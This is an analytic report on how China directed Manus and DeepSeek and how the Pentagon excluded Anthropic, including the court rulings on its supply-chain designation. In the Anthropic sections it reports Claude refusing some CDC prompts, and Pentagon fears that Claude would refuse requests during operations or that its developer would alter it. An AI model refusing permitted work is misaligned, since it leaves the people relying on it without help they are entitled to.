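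Zhang's own verdict is much less favourable. She told Project Syndicate that the crackdown had few if any positive outcomes, failed to bring in new competitors and seems to have entrenched the dominant firms. The findings of Rong and his co-authors support her claim about new competitors. The market regulator had promised fairer competition, so this was a failure by its own standard.

The evidence that Beijing overshot is stronger. It approved Ant's share sale and then stopped it, which a well-informed government would not have done. It then had to spend years reassuring entrepreneurs, which would have been unnecessary if it had judged its force correctly. The firms did obey, but the campaign mostly required them to stop doing things, and officials can order that without knowing much about a business. Regulators can't persuade investors to fund a new company by issuing a decree.

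### The Private Economy Promotion Law

By mid-2023 Beijing wanted the private sector's help with a weak recovery and high youth unemployment. The month Ant settled, the party and the State Council issued joint guidance on helping private firms grow. Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025. On 30 April the legislature's Standing Committee passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May.

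The Private Economy Promotion Law promises private firms equal treatment, forbids unlawful fees and fines, and bars the retroactive use of new rules against them. It also sets personal penalties for officials who break the law. Xu (2025), in *A Great Leap Forward*, calls it a structural reform that gives the private economy a place in the constitutional order. Horsley (2025), in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, finds that it adds little to earlier laws. She thinks the problem was always that officials ignored those laws, and that the new one does too little to change that. An earlier draft would have required governments to report regularly to people's congresses on their treatment of private firms, but legislators dropped this clause without explanation.

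Horsley's objection is persuasive, because the law would probably not have prevented any of the main steps in the campaign. The ban on retroactive rules would have done little for Didi if the regulator could still argue that the violations were continuing. A firm can claim compensation only if officials had made it a specific promise, so the law does not cover a general change of policy that destroys a business, such as the July 2021 order that private tutoring companies become non-profits, which wiped out billions of dollars in market value.

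The law may do more against local governments. It bans "profit-driven" enforcement, in which local authorities pursue companies for the money, and the central government has its own reasons to suppress this practice. Shanghai Municipality (2026) has since issued regulations to implement the law. One Chinese expert whom Horsley cites suggests that a rise in lawsuits by private firms against the government would be a sign that the law is useful, but doubts that many firms will sue, because they want to stay on good terms with their regulators.

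## Manus and DeepSeek: how Beijing directs AI start-ups

Alibaba, Ant and Didi earned most of their money in China and could not realistically leave. An AI start-up can move more easily because its main assets are its staff and code. In 2026 Beijing used very different methods on two such companies. It forced Manus to undo its sale to the American company Meta, and it bought a small stake in DeepSeek.

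### The sale of Manus and its reversal

Manus is an AI agent, a program that can browse the web or write a report with little supervision. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis from the viewpoint of a Chinese disputes lawyer, engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 developed the early version. A related company in Singapore, founded around 2023, became the official developer. Manus came out in March 2025, and by May the business had raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

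In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its China-based employees to Singapore. It also laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Media reports cited in Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* say Manus stopped serving customers in China. Chinese officials apparently allowed the move. On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $3 billion.

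The commerce ministry responded on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, cross-border data and acquisitions, but it did not accuse anyone of breaking them. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* gives the same date for the start of the official process.

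What happened to the founders in March is less certain. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that cites three unnamed people. They said the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, had summoned chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, although both live in Singapore. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reports that they could still travel within the country.

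Chambers points out that The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was unaware of the matter. An exit ban is a legal order against a named person, whereas guidance leaves no order to challenge. But few founders would ignore travel advice from the agency that was deciding their company's future.

On 27 April the planning agency announced that its foreign-investment review office had prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to revoke it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The one-line notice did not name Meta (ABC News, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). It gave no reasons, and Chinese law does not allow an appeal against such a decision. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly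 reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under review rules that took effect in 2021.

The separation took months. On 11 August, Manus said it would "soon" be independent again and that it had to delete some users' data generated since the acquisition "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*). On 1 September, it announced that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founding team.

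The prohibition came 109 days after the ministry announced its assessment, almost exactly as long as Alibaba's antitrust case had taken. Manus needed another 127 days to become independent. Chambers doubts that an AI company can be fully restored to its earlier state, because it is hard to be sure that shared data has been deleted or to separate merged teams.

### How Beijing reached a company in Singapore

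Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but Chinese law covers foreign investment made in China "directly or indirectly". The review rules apply when a foreign investor gains control of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. Control includes any ability to materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, says regulators consider where a company's technology, people and data come from, not just where it is registered.

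Manus still had such ties. Two affiliated companies in Beijing remained active, and the business had not legally separated its Chinese entities from its overseas ones, according to TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026). As of early 2025, Xiao owned 28% of the Beijing company where the research began. The order prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project", a broader term than the shares of the Singapore company. Chambers takes this as a sign that the regulator treated the research in Beijing, the move and the sale as one undertaking. This interpretation is plausible, but Chambers inferred it from outside the regulator.

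The argument from export controls is weaker. TechNode says that core AI algorithms count as restricted technology and that the parties reportedly skipped the required licensing. According to Chambers, however, the relevant entry in the export catalogue is much narrower, and it restricts speech technology and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. The public record does not show that Manus's software meets that condition. Officials listed the export rules in January as something to assess, but they never announced a violation.

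The law explains why Beijing claimed authority over the sale, but not why companies in Singapore and California obeyed. They probably did so in large part because of the founders. Meta was buying a team as well as a product, and if the Financial Times is right, the two people who led that team could not leave China. If it had refused, Meta could have kept its shares in the Singapore company but lost the people who made them valuable.

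Chinese officials defended the decision only in general terms. He Yadong, a commerce ministry spokesperson, said the government supports companies' international business as long as they obey Chinese law and follow the required procedures. Zhou thinks the likely concerns were the loss of technology developed in China, the transfer of data and skilled staff, a move to Singapore that looked like evasion, and the benefit to the United States. Chambers adds that Chinese start-ups benefit from the country's data, inexpensive engineers and cheap electricity, and that China's industry suffers if the successful ones then move abroad and sell themselves to large American companies.

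The companies also have a reasonable case. The Standard quoted a statement that the transaction had "complied fully" with the law. Manus had moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff abroad months before the sale, and offshore structures like its own had long been common among Chinese start-ups. Neither company could put these points to a Chinese court. ByteDance also lost when the United States forced it to give up control of TikTok's American business, but only after the Supreme Court had heard its case and published its reasons.

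### The state buys into DeepSeek

DeepSeek stayed in China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund and refused outside investment until 2026. He changed his mind mainly because rivals were hiring away his researchers, according to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. A funding round would put a price on the company, so he could offer employees shares of known value.

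In early April, press reports put DeepSeek's fundraising target at $300 million, at a valuation of $10 billion. A month later the figures had risen to as much as $4 billion and $50 billion, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). The round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which Liang reportedly provided about 20 billion yuan.

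The state investor was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, set up in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial website 东方财富网, reported on 15 July that the company registry listed the fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28%. The May reports had said the state's main semiconductor fund was also expected to take part, but the July article named no state body other than the AI fund.

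We can estimate what the state paid from a stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage manufacturer. A fund that Korrun had invested in spent 2.9 billion yuan on an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). This values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan. At that valuation, the state's 0.28% stake cost about 0.98 billion yuan (US$140 million), which agrees with ciw.news's figure of roughly 1 billion yuan. The state therefore supplied less than 2% of the money raised.

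The terms of the investment are less well documented. Private investors had to invest through a partnership managed by Liang, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. It was also exempt from the ban on selling, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which adds that Reuters could not verify the details and that DeepSeek did not respond to questions. The registry partly supports this account, listing the fund as a direct shareholder alongside a newly added partnership.

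The state's 0.28% stake in DeepSeek carries a vote, but that vote cannot decide anything because the founder controls roughly 84% of the company. The state's golden share in ByteDance's subsidiary, by contrast, came with a board seat. The DeepSeek deal is unusual because private investors accepted less than a shareholder's normal rights while the state did not.

The stake may be more useful as a source of information. Angela Zhang, whose theory of regulatory cycles explains much of the campaign against Alibaba, says in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that the fund's investment is a way to understand what DeepSeek is doing and nudge it towards Chinese chips. She calls this her interpretation and says very little is public about what happens behind the investment.

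In October, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Registry records in November showed 31 new partners in the round's investment vehicle, 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reported. They included the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

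State bodies therefore have more money in DeepSeek than they did in July, but may not have more influence over the company. The two operators invested through a partnership, and DeepSeek has not published the terms. If the AI fund bought nothing in the second round, its share has shrunk to about 0.23%.

### Huawei chips and limits on travel

The National AI Fund's starting capital came from the third phase of China's semiconductor fund, whose purpose is to make the country less dependent on foreign chips. In an essay in The Wire China, Zhang argues that the investment in DeepSeek serves the same purpose. DeepSeek gives its models away and developers around the world use them, so the better the models run on Chinese chips, the more demand for those chips will grow. DeepSeek's V4 model reportedly runs on Huawei's Ascend processors, the best Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

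The state's stake probably doesn't explain why DeepSeek adapted V4 for Huawei chips, because DeepSeek released the model on 24 April, almost two months before the funding round closed and the fund gained a vote. Officials may have pressed for Huawei chips earlier by other means, or Liang may have expected a reward for using them. But DeepSeek also had a commercial reason, because American export controls and Beijing's own limits on purchases had made Nvidia's best chips hard to get.

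Training a model is harder than running it, so it also matters whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips or only runs it on them. Zhang told The Innovator that DeepSeek had optimised its latest model for inference (running a finished model) on Chinese chips. She cited Meituan, a delivery and services group, as an example of a company that had trained a model entirely on such chips.

Pressure to use less mature chips could delay a developer by months, but that delay is hard to separate from the effects of export controls. In May 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged V4-Pro, the larger version of the model, to be about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Tech Times. Adapting to Huawei's chips may explain some of that gap, but DeepSeek would probably have trailed anyway because its American rivals could buy far more computing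 power.

Travel limits on AI researchers in general are less well documented than those on the Manus founders. Zhang says that the government "reportedly holds back the passports of top AI researchers". Kaiser Kuo, who interviewed her and her co-author in Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, referred to exit bans on leading researchers as though they were common knowledge. Neither named a researcher, an employer or an official order. The treatment of Xiao and Ji makes such limits believable, but it does not show how many people they affect or whether DeepSeek's staff are among them.

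### Platform state capitalism

Zhang and Alex Yang, a management scholar at London Business School, have proposed a theory that covers both cases. They compare the Chinese state to a platform company such as Uber, which sets the rules for drivers and riders without owning the cars. Zhang calls the model "platform state capitalism" and summarises it as "grow, govern, and guard".

The state first gives companies incentives to join an industry. Cities promoted electric cars with free parking and access to busy roads, and some organised test drives. Once an industry exists, the state sets rules for it. Officials brought together more than 120 companies, universities and industry groups to agree on standards for humanoid robots, according to *Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang explain why China's approach to scaling*. When the industry matures, the state limits what can leave, including data, technology,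 capital and skilled people.

Unlike ordinary state capitalism, the theory explains how the state can shape industries whose leading firms are nearly all private. It differs from party-state capitalism in giving the state a mainly economic aim, which is to build value across the whole industry through lower costs and faster learning, even if individual companies make little profit. Yang and Zhang accept that this leads to misguided investment, waste and overcapacity. Zhang also doubts that other countries could copy the model without China's large market and powerful bureaucracy.

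Manus only partly fits the theory. Beijing clearly limited the company's ability to leave by blocking its sale to Meta, but the known incentives to join were modest. Although Manus may have benefited from China's engineers and infrastructure, an American investor led its main funding round. Beijing also acted late, after the headquarters and most of the staff had left China. A state with a settled system of exit controls would presumably have reviewed the move in mid-2025, when it would have been much easier to stop. The sequence looks more like the abrupt swings described in Zhang's earlier theory of regulation.

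Uber also cannot stop a driver from leaving the country. Comparing the state to a platform makes its control over Xiao and Ji sound more contractual than it was, because they do not seem to have been free to give up the platform's benefits and go home to Singapore.

DeepSeek fits the theory better, although state money doesn't explain the company's success, since Liang had already built a world-famous laboratory with private funds. The strongest evidence for the theory is that the state bought only 0.28% of DeepSeek but became the only outside investor with a vote. It would have bought far more if it were trying to own the company, and would hardly have needed the vote if it were interested only in profit. It is not yet known whether the vote affects DeepSeek's decisions. A clearer test would be a decision on which the state and Liang disagree, such as whether to train a model on Huawei's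 chips when better ones are available.

### Will founders start abroad instead?

Beijing's approach could drive ambitious founders to start their companies outside China. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the ruling would chill the country's AI sector. Zhou advises founders to consider from the start where they do their research, who owns the intellectual property and whether key staff can move. For founders who hope to sell to an American company, that advice suggests hiring their first engineers outside China.

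Beijing has also limited the ways capital can leave. Its securities regulator is pushing companies to list in Hong Kong directly instead of through offshore holding companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. The traditional offshore structure suited foreign investors, who may now be less willing to fund early-stage Chinese start-ups.

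One argument for the controls is that they keep technology and talent in China, where other companies can use them. DeepSeek's loss of researchers offers some support for this. Luo Fuli, an important contributor to its V3 model, left to lead AI work at Xiaomi, and others went to ByteDance and Tencent. Their skills remained in the country, and competition for researchers pushed DeepSeek to offer its staff a share in the company. China also has investors who can replace some foreign money, as DeepSeek's two funding rounds showed.

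These are only a few departures, and nobody has shown that travel limits were the reason the researchers stayed in China. High pay and a large domestic industry could have kept them there. The controls probably work on established teams like the one at Manus, whose members have colleagues, relatives and business ties in China. They constrain a Chinese graduate student in California who is deciding where to start a company much less, and what happened to Xiao and Ji gives that student a reason not to go home.

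## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In February 2026 the American government gave Anthropic an ultimatum over two limits the company placed on military use of its Claude models. Unlike Meta and Manus, which obeyed an order that came without reasons or a right of appeal, Anthropic refused and went to court. Two courts have since reached opposite rulings on largely the same facts.

### From supplier to security risk

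American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) has the most detailed chronology. The Pentagon, which the administration renamed the Department of War in 2025, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic for up to $200 million. Government users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

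That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot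 in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even for payroll.

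Michael finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, one business day after the posts. On 4 March, Anthropic received two notices, one under each of two supply-chain laws, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's practical worry was that a supplier's limits could leave soldiers without help in the middle of an operation. If Claude refuses a request during a raid, soldiers can't wait for the company to interpret its usage policy. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. That arrangement would be bad in wartime even if Anthropic always agreed to the exception.

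Testing can reduce this risk but not remove it, because nobody can try every request in advance and even a model's developer can't fully explain its behaviour. Officials could also point to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, said the worry was that Anthropic would go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software", as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports.

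The Pentagon also had an argument about authority. Congress decides what the military may lawfully do, and elected officials and their appointees make decisions within those limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. This argument holds even if Anthropic's two limits are wise, because the next supplier's may not be, and a commander who depends on dozens of suppliers can't plan around each one's policies.

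This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier. It does not by itself show that Anthropic is a security risk, and it does not justify barring contractors from dealing with the company on non-military work.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected first on reliability: Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways existing law was not written to address. If that is right, some uses may be lawful only because legislators never considered them. Congress could fill that gap but had not, and Anthropic did not want to supply the tool in the meantime.

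Anthropic denied that it wanted a veto. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to particular operations. The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

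The company also addressed the two incidents. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation.

Given these facts, there is no reason to fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a battle. They are less reassuring about the possibility that Claude would refuse a request, because a developer's training shapes a model's behavior before anyone deploys it.

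### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. The case before her covered the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company, and the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code.

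Congress passed section 3252 after becoming worried in 2010 that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that this language is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it.

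Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings was an easier question, since the government's own lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Section 3252 allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the Secretary must discuss those measures in a notice to Congress. Hegseth stated that no such measures were available but did not discuss any. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

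Lin also ruled against the government on constitutional grounds. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its speech. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his post, and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo among the reasons the risk had grown. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model.

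Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and use other suppliers.

### The ruling in Washington

The other designation rested on section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.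 The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" the technology an agency buys. Katsas gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, close to "control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. RedState reports that Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". The company's inability to reach a deployed model did not matter, because it had already done the training.

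| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Final verb in the definition | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Does it require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result for the designation | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

Katsas said the two rulings could stand together because one law refers to an "adversary", which implies hostility, while the other refers to "any person". But "any person" doesn't fully settle whether malice is required, since a law can cover everyone and still punish only malicious acts. The result also depended on how "manipulate" was read. Anthropic argued that it should be read in light of "sabotage" and "maliciously", which come just before it. Henderson thought that section 4713 requires the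 same malicious intent as section 3252 and would have found the designation unlawful, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the four verbs, and a person can extract data without malice. But it is unclear where this reading stops. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and so "manipulates" its product in Katsas's sense. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would also be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. The Secretary must still show that the exclusion was reasonable, but the majority judged this leniently, and it resolved doubts about the law in the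 government's favour because national security was involved. Henderson's reading has a clearer limit, though it would leave the Pentagon to deal with an unreliable but honest supplier through ordinary purchasing rules.

### Where the courts really disagree

The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains why the two designations fared differently under their statutes, but not why the courts disagreed about the Constitution.

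The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the designation had harmed it, but found no causal link between the speech and the harm. In its view, Hegseth acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, whereas Lin had found retaliation in the same dispute. The three judges had already called the company's refusal the "impetus" for the designation in an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

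Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view. He tied the threat to the contract clause, which suggests that he would not have carried it out if Amodei had signed. But Anthropic's refusal doesn't explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to cut unrelated ties with the company. A wish to punish Anthropic explains those measures better. Lin had to judge them, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower designation under section 4713. Both courts may therefore be partly right. Anthropic may have been excluded because it refused the clause, and treated so severely because of the public criticism.

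The D.C. Circuit thought that, given the urgency, the Pentagon satisfied due process by informing Anthropic promptly and letting it respond afterwards. Section 4713 requires advance notice, but the majority called the lack of it harmless because a response would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is the least convincing part of the ruling. Hegseth had announced on 27 February that his decision was "final", and if that makes a hearing pointless, officials can avoid giving one by making up their minds early.

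### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

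The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the request to succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Such requests usually fail, but the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction in April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's permanent injunction remains in force, and the National Law Review reported no further action in that case after the D.C. ruling.

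### What contractors have to do

The announcements of 27 February affected other companies before any court ruled. Defence contractors that had built Claude into their products began looking for replacements. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the government's measures. Trade associations told the California court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

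The exclusion that remains is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The ban covers only work on that contract, so a company may still use Claude in its back office. But it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it or its subcontractors use Claude for the Pentagon's work, and it should be able to prove that it keeps other uses separate. Some contractors will probably find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether.

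The Pentagon has also applied the exclusion unevenly. Earlier in the year it asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and it set a deadline of 30 September for ending all activities involving the company. Yet by 19 October it had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which Steptoe considers necessary for applying the ban broadly. Officials have also suggested that contractors may not use Claude on certain systems even for work outside a Pentagon contract, which may go beyond what the law allows. The technology trade body CCIA objects to this kind of uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

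### What it cost Anthropic

The figures for lost sales are Anthropic's own forecasts. It told the California court that full enforcement would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The government replied with press reports from April and June showing that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these little weight because she had blocked the measures in March. The growth shows that a month of threats did not ruin the company, but not what full enforcement would have done.

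The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the billions in Anthropic's forecast must have come from other customers. Hegseth's ban on all dealings with military contractors was the greater commercial danger, but it is no longer in force. The section 4713 designation applies only to work for the Pentagon, so it probably costs Anthropic a small part of what the company feared, plus whatever it loses from customers who prefer to avoid trouble.

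### Who got what they wanted

The government wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. It first applied informal pressure, then used its procurement power to exclude Anthropic as a supplier. Federal agencies complied on the day of the president's post. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended all Anthropic models, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude.

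Anthropic did not comply on the main point. It had dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, but in October it was still defending the last two in court. In 2021, Alibaba had waived even its right to a hearing. Anthropic had less to fear from a lawsuit than Alibaba did, since it could still discuss Mythos with the White House a month after suing the government.

Exclusion is also a poor way to make a company supply a product on the government's terms. The threat is most useful before it is carried out, because afterwards the company has already suffered much of the harm and the government has given up the supplier it wanted. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was the one aimed at getting Claude itself, but Hegseth did not use the act.

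The exclusion may have worked better on other companies than on Anthropic. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, probably for its rivals and the Pentagon's contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Hegseth's ban denies the military a model he had praised to Amodei three days earlier, but if enough other developers accept the "all lawful uses" clause, the military can get most of what it wanted without Anthropic's consent.

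## Government purchasing as a means of control

The Pentagon threatened to stop buying Claude, but Anthropic kept its two limits, partly because it hardly needed the Pentagon's money. Governments can still influence AI companies through purchasing, but only when they have bargaining power.

### When a buyer can direct a seller

A buyer has most power over a company that depends on its orders, as SenseTime did on its "smart city" contracts. The American frontier developers depend much less on government orders. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, passed $47 billion in May 2026. The full $200 million of the Pentagon's two-year agreement, even if paid in a single year, would have been about 0.4% of that. In February, when Hegseth issued his ultimatum, the run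 rate was $14 billion and the same sum would have been about 1.4%. The federal spending database lists only one other contract with Anthropic, a State Department award of $18,960.

A small customer can still have power if it controls something the seller can't get elsewhere. A police force has surveillance video, and a defence ministry grants the clearances a company needs for secret work. Prestige may also give a customer power. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. However, firms already interested in defence work may have been more willing to take part, and the study predates the frontier developers' large Pentagon contracts.

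A buyer also gains power when others copy its terms. A single $200 million contract matters little to a company of Anthropic's size, but a condition that every federal agency and military contractor adopts would affect a much larger market. Hegseth banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic in an attempt to add their purchasing power to the government's.

A seller also has power if it is hard to replace. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still completing a "fast-tracked" migration away from Claude on 11 September, two weeks after Trump's six-month deadline.

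### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Under this language, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a higher one specific to AI (Defense One, 2026).

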